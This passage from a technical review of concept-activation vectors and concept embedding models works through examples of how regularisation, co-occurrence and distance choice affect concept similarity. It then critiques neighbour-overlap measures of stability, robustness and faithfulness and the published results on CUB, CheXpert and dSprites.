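d₁ = 0.75·(1, 1) + 0.25·(1, −1)
d₂ = 0.75·(1, 1) − 0.25·(1, −1)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each part by its variance. The shared part shrinks from 0.75 to about 0.39, and the opposing part grows from 0.25 to 2.5. This improves classification, because a small shift is easier to detect where there is little noise. If the concept is present in half of the images, the normal classifies about 75% of them correctly, compared with about 67% for the difference of means.

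An analyst who has only the normal, w₁, can recover the other direction, d₁, by multiplying w₁ by Σ. Haufe and colleagues derive this kind of conversion for linear models in general, and brain researchers still use it. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it as a = Σ_X w, where Σ_X is the covariance of all the input features, to find which connections are associated with a task.

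### Tests on trained networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. They call the vector normal to the classifier's decision boundary a filter-CAV and their alternative a pattern-CAV. For concepts marked present or absent, the pattern-CAV is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. To test both against a true direction they could measure, they added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed single parts of computer-drawn birds. The true direction for each image was its activations with the concept minus its activations without it.

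The pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the filter-CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets. The filter-CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Both results match the theory. The first also follows partly from the design of the test, because the average of many before-and-after differences is itself a difference of means. The experiment shows that the gap between the two CAVs occurs in real networks as well as in constructed examples.

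It also affects what people can do with the vectors. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to depend less on a given direction, so that they would stop using the timestamp as a shortcut. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction, as estimated by an attribution method, fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern-CAV. With four kinds of filter-CAV, it fell no lower than 0.54. The benefit was less clear in ResNet18, where the share fell only from 0.30 to 0.28 and accuracy on clean images dropped from 84% to 76%.

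Pahde and colleagues say that filter-CAVs might be a better choice than pattern-CAVs for detecting whether a concept is present. They tested each vector against its own concept's true direction, so their tests don't show how well either kind captures relationships between concepts.

Filter-CAVs are also weak for that purpose because they depend on the classifier's settings. Analysts usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. In the two-activation example, a ridge penalty of strength λ amounts to adding λ to both variances before computing the normal. The cosine between the two concepts is −0.95 with no penalty, 0 at λ = 0.8 and 0.73 at λ = 10. As the penalty grows, it approaches 0.8, the cosine between the mean differences. A setting that many people would leave at its default can therefore determine whether two concepts look similar. Pahde and colleagues also found filter-CAVs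 sensitive to the random seed when examples are few. Raman and colleagues used classifier-based CAVs, so some of the instability they report may come from the classifiers rather than the networks.

The difference of means avoids these settings, but it has other problems. The first is that the angle between two concepts depends on how each activation is scaled. In the example, multiplying the first activation by 10 raises the cosine between the mean differences from 0.8 to 0.99, because that activation then dominates both vectors. Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern-CAV as invariant under feature scaling, but only in the sense that it still follows the concept's signal after rescaling.

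The other problem is that a difference of means also includes whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. Suppose a network represents "grey wing" on one activation and "grey tail" on another, with no overlap and very little noise. Suppose also that 80% of birds with grey wings have grey tails, compared with 10% of other birds, and that the same holds with wings and tails swapped. The difference of means for "grey wing" is then (1, 0.7), since 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the one for "grey tail" is (0.7, 1). These have a cosine of 0.94, whereas the normals are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and have a cosine near 0.

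Both cosines are correct. The first is high because grey wings and grey tails occur together in the photographs, and the other is low because this network represents them separately. An analyst who used only mean differences could mistake a relationship that comes entirely from the choice of images for one in the network. One safeguard is to balance the examples so that grey tails are equally common in the positive and negative images. In this simplified network, the two methods would then agree.

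### Vectors built from the boundary itself

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, proposes a third construction. It finds pairs of activations that mark the boundary between two concepts, such as the digits 7 and 0, with one activation from each concept. Each pair gives a unit vector pointing from the 7 to the 0. The concept boundary vector is the direction most similar to these unit vectors on average. This method uses only examples near the boundary, whereas a difference of means uses all of them. Finding the pairs adds computing time.

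Walker compared these vectors with CAVs in a 64-activation layer of a small network trained on handwritten digits. In almost all cases, a small step along the boundary vector raised the output for the target digit more than a step along the CAV. The boundary vectors also differed more from one another. For example, the vector from 7 to 0 was similar to the one from 9 to 0 but unlike the one from 6 to 0. Walker suggests that this reflects how one would redraw each digit as a zero, which is plausible but hard to check.

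Another test checked whether the vector between the first and second digits plus the vector between the second and third resembles the vector between the first and third. Boundary vectors passed more often than CAVs. This is only modest evidence that boundary vectors capture meaning, because differences of means always pass, since (μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₂ − μ₃) = μ₁ − μ₃.

Each boundary vector also belongs to a pair of concepts. Ten digits give 90 boundary vectors, counting each direction separately, so they don't form a concept basis in Raman and colleagues' sense unless the analyst chooses a common negative for every concept.

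### Why a CEM's vectors need not reflect relationships

The analyst has fewer choices to make with a CEM, but its design creates a more basic difficulty. The following argument is a deduction from the architecture and loss that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published, not a published result.

Neither the concept term nor the label term of that loss compares two concepts. Each concept has its own layers for producing its "present" and "absent" vectors, c⁺ and c⁻, and the label predictor has separate weights for each concept's numbers. The concepts share only the image network that feeds these layers and the scoring layer that turns c⁺ and c⁻ into a probability. Of these two, only the scoring layer acts on the concept vectors.

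That leaves a great deal of freedom. Write the scoring layer as

p = σ(w⁺·c⁺ + w⁻·c⁻ + b),

and add the same vector t to both versions of one concept on every image. The sum inside σ changes by (w⁺ + w⁻)·t. If t is chosen so that this is zero, the probability stays the same. The mixed vector becomes

p·(c⁺ + t) + (1 − p)·(c⁻ + t) = c + t,

so it moves by t on every image. A linear label predictor then adds the same constant to each label's score every time, and its own constant terms can cancel that. Every prediction and both parts of the loss are unchanged. So is the effect of any intervention, because the mixture moves by t whatever value p has. With 16 numbers per concept, the condition on t rules out only one direction and leaves 15 free.

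For example, let each vector have two numbers, with w⁺ = (2, 1) and w⁻ = (−1, −1). Suppose the average vectors are (2.0, 0.5) for "grey wing" and (2.1, 0.6) for "grey tail", which are 0.14 apart. Adding 3 to the second number in both versions of "grey tail" changes the score by 3 − 3 = 0, but it moves the average for "grey tail" to (2.1, 3.6) and increases the distance to 3.1. The original and altered models make identical predictions, although "grey tail" may no longer be among the nearest neighbours of "grey wing".

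A CEM's layers end with a function that bends at zero, so the model can make such a shift exactly only if no number crosses zero on the way, and otherwise only approximately. A label predictor with more than one layer, such as the two-layer one in Raman and colleagues' intervention experiments, still allows the shift, because the constants in its first layer can absorb it.

By this argument, the loss permits a basis without relationships, but training won't necessarily produce one. Related concepts might still get similar vectors as a side effect, since their layers take the same hidden activations as input and learn from similar annotations. But those layers start from different random values, and nothing in the loss pushes them to become similar. Appearing in the same images doesn't do much to make two concepts' CEM vectors similar either. If exactly the same images have grey wings and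 grey tails, the two concepts' CAVs are trained on the same activations and come out the same, apart from any randomness in fitting. Their CEM vectors are also averaged over the same images, but different layers produce each concept's vectors, so the averages can be far apart.

This also makes distances between CEM vectors harder to interpret than distances between CAVs. The seventh number of every CAV in a basis refers to the same unit of the network, but in a CEM the seventh numbers for "grey wing" and "grey tail" come from separate units. The shared scoring layer is the only part of the design that gives them a common meaning.

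## How to compare two concept bases

Suppose an analyst trains the same CEM twice, changing only the random seed, and the average vector for "grey wing" is (2.0, 0.5) in the first run and (0.5, 2.0) in the second. The second run may have learned the same units in the opposite order. Subtracting one vector from the other does not show whether the difference is real or just this harmless reordering. Comparing each concept's nearest neighbours is safer because they depend only on distances within a single basis.

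### Why the coordinates don't match

Several changes to a representation leave it essentially the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the main ones. Reordering the units, which have no natural order, preserves every distance and angle, as does rotating or reflecting all the vectors together. Adding the same vector to all of them preserves distances. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant preserves angles and rescales all distances equally. After any of these changes, each concept's nearest neighbour by straight-line distance stays the same. The shift of a CEM's "grey tail" vector in the previous section is different because it moves only that concept.

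Some researchers go further and treat two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map turns one into the other, since the next linear layer could undo the map. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that all full-rank representations become equivalent when the vectors have more dimensions than there are items. This rules out the criterion for most CAV bases. With 112 concepts and 2,000 activations, an invertible linear map can turn any set of linearly independent vectors into any other, so all such bases would count as equivalent.

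### Neighbour overlap

Raman and colleagues define the distance between two bases B and B′ as

δ(B, B′) = 1 − (1/k) · Σ |N(j) ∩ N′(j)| / t, summed over the k concepts j,

where N(j) is the set of the t concepts nearest to concept j in B, and N′(j) is the same for B′. The fraction is the share of concept j's neighbours that the two bases have in common. Its average over all concepts is the neighbour overlap, and the distance is 1 minus the overlap.

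Here is a small case with invented numbers, four concepts and one neighbour each (t = 1):

| Concept | Vector in B | Nearest in B | Vector in B′ | Nearest in B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wing | (0, 0) | Grey tail | 0 | Grey tail |
| Grey tail | (0, 1) | Grey wing | 1 | Grey wing |
| Yellow head | (5, 0) | Yellow neck | 6 | Yellow neck |
| Yellow neck | (5, 1) | Yellow head | 3 | Grey tail |

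Three of the four neighbours are the same in both bases, so the overlap is 0.75 and the distance is 0.25. The comparison works even though the vectors have two numbers in B and only one in B′.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) had already used this measure for word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, they compared each word's ten nearest neighbours across training runs. In three word2vec models trained on the same newspaper articles about the arts, pairs of models shared an average of only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". Rare words were less stable than common ones, and words of medium frequency varied greatly in stability. An average over all concepts could hide similar differences, so reporting the overlap for each concept is also useful.

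The measure ignores the order of the neighbours and their distances. With t = 3, a concept that drops from third nearest to fourth counts the same as one that drops to last. The measure also assigns t neighbours to a concept that isn't related to any other. Those neighbours are largely arbitrary, which lowers the overlap between two bases that may both be good.

The choice of t depends on how many related concepts a typical concept has. Raman and colleagues used t = 1 for Coloured MNIST, where each digit has one matching colour, and t = 3 for their other datasets. When they varied t from 1 to 7 on CUB, the label basis's agreement with their reference relationships rose sharply up to t = 3 and changed little after that.

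Comparing neighbour lists requires a rule for ordering concepts that are equally distant. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which applies neighbour overlap to whole networks, fixes this rule in advance. A careless rule can make two bases appear to agree when they don't. For example, if the software breaks ties by the order of the concepts in a file, two bases in which every distance is tied will have identical neighbour lists. Ties may well occur in the label basis, because its vectors contain only ones and zeros.

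### The overlap to expect by chance

Two unrelated bases will still share some neighbours. Take one concept, and suppose that its t neighbours in B′ are a random draw from the other k − 1 concepts. Each of its neighbours in B then has a probability of t/(k − 1) of being in that draw. The expected number of shared neighbours is t · t/(k − 1), and dividing by t gives

expected overlap = t/(k − 1).

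The average over all concepts has the same expected value. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves the equivalent result for networks' representations of their inputs, assuming that no two distances are equal.

On CUB, with 112 concepts and t = 3, the chance level is 3/111 ≈ 0.027. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays for which Raman and colleagues use 13 concepts, it is 3/12 = 0.25. An overlap of 0.25 would therefore be about nine times the chance level on CUB but equal to chance on CheXpert.

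This formula gives only an average. To see how far chance can stray from it, an analyst can shuffle the concept names in one basis, compute the overlap again and repeat this a few hundred times. Shuffling keeps the geometry of both bases but breaks the link between them. The p-value is

p = (1 + m)/(K + 1),

where K is the number of shuffles and m is the number that score at least as high as the true pairing. If 3 of 499 shuffles do, p is 4/500 = 0.008. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 500 for each pair of models.

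The spread matters most when there are few concepts. If each concept's neighbours were drawn independently, the chance overlap would have a standard deviation of about 0.009 on CUB but 0.06 on CheXpert. The true spread is probably larger, because agreements tend to come in pairs. If "grey tail" is a neighbour of "grey wing", then "grey wing" is usually a neighbour of "grey tail" too.

Some care is needed with the shuffling itself:

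- The analyst should find the neighbours again after each shuffle, using the same rule for ties. In the case where every distance is tied, every shuffle would then score 1, which would expose the problem.
- If the analyst compares CAVs from several layers and reports the best match, each shuffle should go through the same search. Gröger and colleagues show that the best of many chance scores rises with the number of layers compared.
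- Gröger and colleagues also warn that items which come in groups need restricted shuffles. CUB's concepts do come in groups, such as the wing colours. Two bases could beat an ordinary shuffle just because both place the wing colours together. Shuffling names only within each group tests whether the bases agree on anything finer.

Two bases can overlap more than chance predicts and still have little in common. An overlap of 0.06 on CUB would be clearly above chance, but the bases would disagree on 94% of neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) takes a similar view of image and text models. Their overlap among 15 million items was about 800 times the chance level, but the paper argues that this multiple is not the relevant measure.

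### Four criteria

Raman and colleagues use neighbour overlap to define four properties that a good concept basis should have, each scored so that higher is better.

| Criterion | Bases compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two from the same data and method, with different random seeds | Average overlap |
| Robustness | One from the original data, one from slightly altered data | Overlap |
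| Responsiveness | One from the original data, one from data replaced by noise | 1 − overlap |
| Faithfulness | The concept basis and a reference basis of each concept's association with the labels | Overlap |

Low **stability** can come from the network or from the extraction. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) finds that a CAV changes with the random examples used to fit it, and that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of those examples. An analyst can separate the two sources by first fitting CAVs several times to one network, then comparing networks.

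To test **robustness**, Raman and colleagues flip each concept mark with a probability of 1% and add random noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that is about a fifth of the range, which is large for a test of small changes. The flips affect rare concepts more than common ones. If 10% of images have a concept, about 8% of its "present" marks are wrong after the flips. If 5% have it, as with the rarest concepts in CUB, about 16% are wrong.

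The test for **responsiveness** replaces every mark with a coin flip and every pixel with a random value. A basis learned from such data should share neighbours with the original only by chance, which gives an expected score of 0.97 on CUB and 0.75 on CheXpert. A procedure that returned random vectors would score just as well. So this criterion can only detect a procedure that ignores the data by always returning the same vectors. It is useful mainly alongside robustness, which random vectors fail.

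Raman and colleagues tested these criteria on an artificial task with four concepts. One linear model predicted the labels from the concepts, and another used the raw inputs plus random weights on the concepts. The second was less stable, and its relationships between concepts didn't change even under heavy noise. This shows that the criteria can detect a model designed to fail them. Raman and colleagues also report that on most of their datasets, more robust representations had less leakage. But that comparison covers only CEMs and the label basis, so the result could be due to another difference between the two.

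### What faithfulness measures

The reference basis for faithfulness gives each concept a list with one number per label. For concept j and label l, the number is

s_l(j) = Σ f(g(x))_l over images with concept j − Σ f(g(x))_l over images without it,

where f(g(x))_l is the model's predicted score for label l. Concepts that go with the same labels should get similar lists.

Raman and colleagues take the predictions from a separate VGG16 network to avoid favouring any concept-based model. So a basis can be faithful in this sense without describing how its own model makes predictions.

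One flaw is that the formula subtracts sums instead of averages. Let T_l be the total score for label l over all images. The formula then equals twice the sum of label l's scores over images with the concept, minus T_l. For a rare concept, that sum is small, so each entry in its list is close to −T_l regardless of which labels the concept is associated with.

For example, suppose there are 500 photographs of pigeons and 500 of crows, and the model gives each the right label with a score of 1. Concept A appears in 10 photographs, all of pigeons. Concept B appears in 10 photographs, all of crows. Concept C appears in 400 photographs, all of pigeons. The scores for (pigeon, crow) are

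- A: (−480, −500)
- B: (−500, −480)
- C: (300, −500).

The distance from A to B is 28, but the distance from A to C is 780, even though A and C both indicate pigeons. Using averages instead of sums changes the lists for A, B and C to about (0.51, −0.51), (−0.51, 0.51) and (0.83, −0.83). A is then closer to C (0.46) than to B (1.43), as it should be.

A second problem is that faithfulness on CUB is close to agreement with the annotations. Suppose the reference model is always right and all photographs of a species have the same concept marks, as they do after the majority vote. If species l has n photographs, s_l(j) is n when the species has concept j and −n when it doesn't. If every species also has the same number of photographs, the distance between two concepts depends only on how many species have exactly one of them. The same is true of their distance in the label basis. The two bases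 would therefore have the same neighbours, apart from ties, and the label basis would get a perfect score. This gives the label basis a built-in advantage, so its faithfulness on CUB isn't independent evidence of its quality.

As noted earlier, this score also measures a concept's association with the label, not its effect.

### The choice of distance

Neighbour overlap requires a distance between vectors, and in the label basis the usual one favours rare concepts. If n_i and n_j images have two concepts and n_ij have both, then

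squared Euclidean distance = n_i + n_j − 2·n_ij
cosine = n_ij / √(n_i · n_j).

Consider two pairs of concepts in a set of 100 images:

| Pair | Images with each concept | Images with both | Squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare concepts | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two common concepts | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.8 |

The rare concepts are closer by Euclidean distance, although they never occur together, while the common pair is closer by cosine. Raman and colleagues state that a small distance between label vectors means two concepts often co-occur, but the rare pair is a counterexample if the distance is Euclidean. The sums in the faithfulness formula also bring rare concepts closer together, so the label basis and the reference basis could agree partly because both group concepts by how common they are.

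Raman and colleagues tested three distances on the same concept vectors. Euclidean and cosine distances gave fairly similar neighbours, while Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, gave different ones. They concluded that their results might have changed only if they had chosen Manhattan distance.

This is only partly reassuring. For vectors of ones and zeros, the Manhattan distance equals the squared Euclidean distance, so the two rank neighbours in the same order. The difference they found therefore can't come from the label basis, and the similarity between Euclidean and cosine may not apply to it either. In word embeddings, by contrast, Wendlandt and colleagues found comparable stability with cosine, Manhattan and Euclidean distances. The effect of the choice of distance seems to depend on the kind of vector, so it needs checking for each basis.

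Cosine is the better choice for the label basis if the aim is to capture co-occurrence. It also suits CAVs, where the direction matters and the length depends partly on the classifier's settings. But it changes when all the vectors shift by the same amount, as in the earlier example of regular and irregular structures. CEM averages could easily share such an offset, and subtracting the mean vector of the basis first removes it. Once all vectors have length 1, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance no longer matters, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

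### Correlating whole similarity matrices

Another approach is to compare all the distances, not just the shortest. The analyst lists the distance between every pair of concepts in one basis, does the same for the other basis in the same order, and computes the correlation between the two lists. In the four-concept example above, the correlation is 0.55.

This idea is the core of representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. A close relative is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses inner products in place of distances. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes both as comparisons of matrices that hold the similarity of every item to every other. If K and K′ are two such matrices after centring, then

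CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖K′‖),

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator keeps the score at 1 or below.

These methods can detect some differences that neighbour overlap misses. If one basis places mutually exclusive concepts unusually far apart and the other doesn't, their neighbour lists may be identical, but their correlation will fall. The drawback is that the correlation depends mainly on how the two bases arrange unrelated concepts, because most pairs of concepts have little to do with each other. CUB's 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs, and the lists of three nearest neighbours include at most 336 of them.

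CKA also has a chance level that rises with the length of the vectors, as Gröger and colleagues show. The effect could be large for concept bases, which have few items and often long vectors. For two unrelated sets of 112 random vectors with d independent, normally distributed entries, the expected CKA is roughly d/(d + 112), which is 0.125 for vectors of 16 numbers and 0.95 for vectors of 2,000. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so both matrices have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike. Correlating only the off-diagonal entries avoids this, because the average correlation over all shuffles is then zero.

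The choice of method can change the conclusion. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that vision and language models represent the world more similarly as they improve, comparing 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Their items were inputs rather than concepts, but the result is a good reason to prefer neighbour overlap or to calibrate CKA by shuffling.

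### Similarity weighted by the task

All of these methods give equal weight to every direction in a network's activations, including directions that don't affect the prediction. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similarity measure that takes the task into account.

They train an ordinary classifier on the activations for a yes-or-no task. Let p be its predicted probability for an activation, and let g be the gradient of its output before conversion to a probability, which is the direction in which that output rises fastest. They then compute

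F = average of p(1 − p) · g·gᵀ

over activations for which p is between 0.2 and 0.8, where the classifier is least sure. The similarity between two directions q and d is

qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq · dᵀFd),

which lies between −1 and 1. Two directions are similar if moving along them changes the prediction in the same way.

For example, if g is always (1, 0), only the first activation affects the prediction. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) then have an ordinary cosine of −0.92 but a task-aligned similarity of 1, because both raise the output equally.

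Parisini and colleagues use this to look for missing concepts. They compare the concept directions in a CBM with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns features from the activations without concept labels. Two known concepts and one of these features are "frustrated" if their similarities contradict one another. For example, positive and negative sentiment might have opposite effects on a prediction, but both be similar to a feature for sentiment intensity. Since both are similar to intensity, they should be similar to each other, but they aren't. The frustration of a pair of known concepts is the size of their strongest contradiction with any of the autoencoder's features, from 0 to 1.

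They tested the measure in four settings. In the first, the known concepts were the distances to the North and South Poles, and the hidden concept was depth. Going deeper shortens both distances on a round Earth but changes neither on a flat one. The second used 600 artificial datasets in which the hidden concepts opposed the correlations between known ones, reinforced them, or were independent of the known concepts. The third and fourth were real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns in 887 CUB photographs. For each real task, they trained one CBM with a frustrating third concept and one without it.

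| Setting | Change | Task-aligned frustration | Euclidean frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poles and depth | Flat to round Earth | 0.126 to 0.198 | 0.049 to 0.045 |
| Artificial data | Reinforcing to opposing | 0.028 to 0.037 | 0.0074 to 0.0080 |
| Sarcasm | Third concept included to omitted | 0.005 to 0.045 | 0.0013 to 0.0010 |
| Gulls and terns | Third concept included to omitted | 0.006 to 0.068 | 0.0070 to 0.0072 |

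The task-aligned measure rose in every setting, while the Euclidean version barely changed. This is good evidence that the choice of similarity affects which relationships an analyst can detect, but weaker evidence that the task-aligned measure isolates contradictions. In the artificial data, that measure was 0.016 when hidden and known concepts were independent and 0.028 with reinforcing hidden concepts, so more than half of the rise to 0.037 occurred without any contradiction built into the data.

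The results on real data are also fragile. Both results have a p-value of 0.0488 over only ten cross-validation folds, which share much of their training data. A third concept that fits the existing pattern would have been a useful control, since adding any concept might change the directions of the other two. Parisini and colleagues chose the range from 0.2 to 0.8 because it gave the strongest result in the flat-Earth test, although the other ranges they tried gave effects in the same direction.

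An analyst could use the task-aligned similarity instead of cosine to find each concept's neighbours, which would bring the comparison closer to what matters for predictions. This would work for CAVs, which lie in a network's activation space, but not directly for CEM averages, whose values come from different units for each concept. The similarity's weights also come from a separate classifier, and the concept-based model may rely on other directions.

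## What measurements of concept bases have found

Raman and colleagues applied the four criteria to CAVs, CEM averages, Concept2Vec and the label basis on four image datasets. On CUB, a concept's neighbours in the CAV and CEM bases were no more repeatable across training runs than random ones. They found better results on simpler data but did not establish why.

### The datasets and the training

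| Dataset | Concepts | Training images | Neighbours compared (t) | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 20 | 60,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| dSprites | Not stated | 2,500 | 3 | Unknown |
| CUB | 112 | 4,796 | 3 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert | 13 | 2,500 | 3 | 0.25 |

The dSprites images are simple computer-drawn shapes that vary in form, position, size and orientation. Raman and colleagues chose ten combinations of these attributes and treated each as a class. In CheXpert, the concepts come from medical notes, and the model predicts whether an X-ray shows "no condition".

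The CEMs trained for 25 epochs, or passes through the training images. This amounted to 1.5 million image presentations on coloured MNIST, but only about 120,000 on CUB and 62,500 on dSprites and CheXpert. The CAVs came from a VGG16 network, and a VGG16 trained for 25 epochs supplied the reference predictions for faithfulness. Concept2Vec also trained for 25 epochs, and longer training made little difference to its vectors. The paper names a ResNet as the CEM's image network, though only in its account of the intervention experiments. It reports using three random seeds.

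### Matching digits to colours

In coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits and ten colours has one obvious partner. Raman and colleagues counted how often a concept's nearest neighbour was its partner. This was true for 100% of concepts with CAVs, Concept2Vec and the label basis, and for 87% ± 19% with CEMs. A randomly chosen neighbour would be the partner about 5% of the time.

The perfect scores for CAVs and the label basis are weak evidence of what a network has learned. Partner concepts appear in exactly the same images, so their label vectors are identical, and even an untrained network would probably give them similar CAVs.

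The robustness test supports this reading. After the 1% flips, partners no longer had exactly the same examples. The CAVs' overlap with the original basis was only 0.12, so about two concepts in twenty kept their nearest neighbour. The noise added to the images could also explain the low overlap. An appendix to the paper describes all the models' representations on this dataset as stable and robust, which doesn't fit the CAVs' result.

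The CEM result is more informative because partners usually ended up close even though nothing in a CEM's design forces them together. Although training can shift one concept's vectors freely, as described earlier, it evidently doesn't always scatter them.

If the spread of 19 points is a standard deviation over three runs, one run must have matched only about 60–65% of concepts and the other two nearly all of them, because no run can exceed 100%. For example, scores of 100%, 100% and 60% would give the published figures. In that case, the CEM's mismatches on this dataset came mostly from one bad run rather than from a steady 13% in every run.

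### The scores on the other datasets

Responsiveness can't distinguish the methods. It ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on CUB, where unrelated bases would score 0.97, and from 0.73 to 0.79 on CheXpert, where they would score 0.75.

These scores still give an estimate of the missing chance level on dSprites. One minus responsiveness is the overlap between the original basis and one learned from noise, which should be close to chance. On dSprites this overlap ranges from 0.12 to 0.22, and the table uses the middle of that range as a rough guide.

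| Dataset and criterion | Chance | CAV | CEM | Concept2Vec | Label basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, stability | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| CUB, robustness | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| CUB, faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert, stability | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| CheXpert, robustness | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CheXpert, faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
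| dSprites, stability | ~0.17 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| dSprites, robustness | ~0.17 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| dSprites, faithfulness | ~0.17 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The label basis has a stability of 1.00 by construction, since it involves no training.

On CUB, the CAV and CEM bases are about as stable between runs as unrelated bases would be. Each of the 112 concepts has three listed neighbours, which makes 336 in total, and about nine of these should match between two runs by chance. The CEM's score corresponds to about ten matches and the CAVs' to about three.

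The CAVs' robustness of 0.00 means at most one match, which is surprisingly few. Differences in the lengths of the vectors could explain it. When two vectors u and v are at right angles,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²,

so if all the CAVs were nearly at right angles, the three shortest would be the nearest neighbours of almost every concept. Two random sets of three concepts out of 112 have no member in common 92% of the time, and the overlap would then be close to zero. In that case the score would reflect the lengths of the CAVs rather than their directions. But the similar neighbours that Raman and colleagues found with cosine and Euclidean distances count against this explanation if their check included CAVs.

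Faithfulness on CUB is low, but it is two to three times the chance level. A basis can agree slightly with the reference and still look random when compared with another run. Suppose each run finds a given reference neighbour with probability f, independently of other runs, and fills the remaining places at random. The expected overlap between two runs is

f² + (1 − f)² · t/(k − 1 − t).

For f = 0.08 on CUB, this gives 0.030, compared with 0.027 for unrelated bases. The study therefore can't rule out that the CAVs weakly reflect real relationships between concepts. The small difference could also come from frequency, since the reference basis partly groups concepts by how common they are.

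The label basis itself scores only 0.73, despite its built-in advantage on this criterion, so the reference is probably imperfect too.

On CheXpert, the CAVs' stability is at chance, but the CEM's is not. A CEM with a faithfulness of 0.41 should have a stability of about 0.28 by the formula above, but the measured value is 0.44 ± 0.07, so the runs seem to agree on some neighbours that are not in the reference basis. What these neighbours have in common is unknown, and the small number of concepts makes any estimate rough.

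On dSprites, the stability scores of CAVs and CEMs, 0.56 and 0.71, are low relative to the label basis but several times the estimated chance level. Raman and colleagues describe both as having low stability. The CEM's neighbours are fairly repeatable but mostly differ from the reference neighbours, so stability alone would be a poor guide to whether this basis is correct.

On dSprites, the label basis has perfect stability, but flipping 1% of the marks reduces its overlap with the original to about chance. Raman and colleagues point out that the concepts in this dataset are only weakly correlated. Many distances in the label basis may therefore be tied or nearly tied, so a few changed marks could reorder them. Raman and colleagues present this basis as an upper bound on performance, but CAVs score higher on robustness for this dataset, at 0.40 compared with 0.19.

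Raman and colleagues also grouped the concepts into trees with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. On CUB, concepts with similar meanings were side by side in the trees for the label basis and Concept2Vec, while the trees for CAVs and CEMs had no visible pattern. Another clustering method gave similar results. This is weak additional evidence, since it relies on visual inspection and uses the same vectors as the scores.

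### What could explain the result on CUB

The label basis kept 97% of its neighbours after the 1% flips, and in a separate test its robustness stayed fairly high until Raman and colleagues flipped at least a quarter of the annotations. CUB's annotations therefore contain clear relationships, which the CAV and CEM bases fail to reproduce. The study doesn't separate three possible reasons for this failure.

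Raman and colleagues mainly interpret their results to mean that the network may lack the relationships between concepts, although they also mention fluctuations in the methods.

CAVs from other networks do seem to capture relationships between concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how well CAVs match their intended concepts, reports a cosine of 0.535 between "countertop" and "toilet", 0.448 between "bush" and "river", and −0.374 between "sky" and "toilet". Things found in the same scenes have similar vectors. But pictures of bathrooms can be positive examples for several of these concepts at once, so the pattern may come from the examples as much as from the network.

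**The extraction may be too noisy.** A new seed can change the vectors without any change in what the network has learned. For example, about 71% of Concept2Vec's neighbours on CUB change between runs, even though it gets the same annotations every time and uses no image network.

More examples should reduce the variance of CAVs. *α-TCAV* (2026) confirms, for several ways of computing CAVs, Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. The random choice of three comparison concepts for each CAV adds more noise.

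A concept vector can classify well even when its direction still depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed concept vectors in language models from short stories with a concept and short stories with its opposite, using differences of means. With eight stories on each side, the probability that a vector ranked a new story with the concept above one with its opposite was 0.81–0.93. But two vectors for the same concept, computed from different sets of eight stories on each side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine similarity was 0.91–0.93.

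A concept present in 5% of CUB photographs has about 240 positive training examples, so having too few examples may not be the main cause. But the comparison is rough, because Raman and colleagues used classifier normals, which can be much less stable than differences of means.

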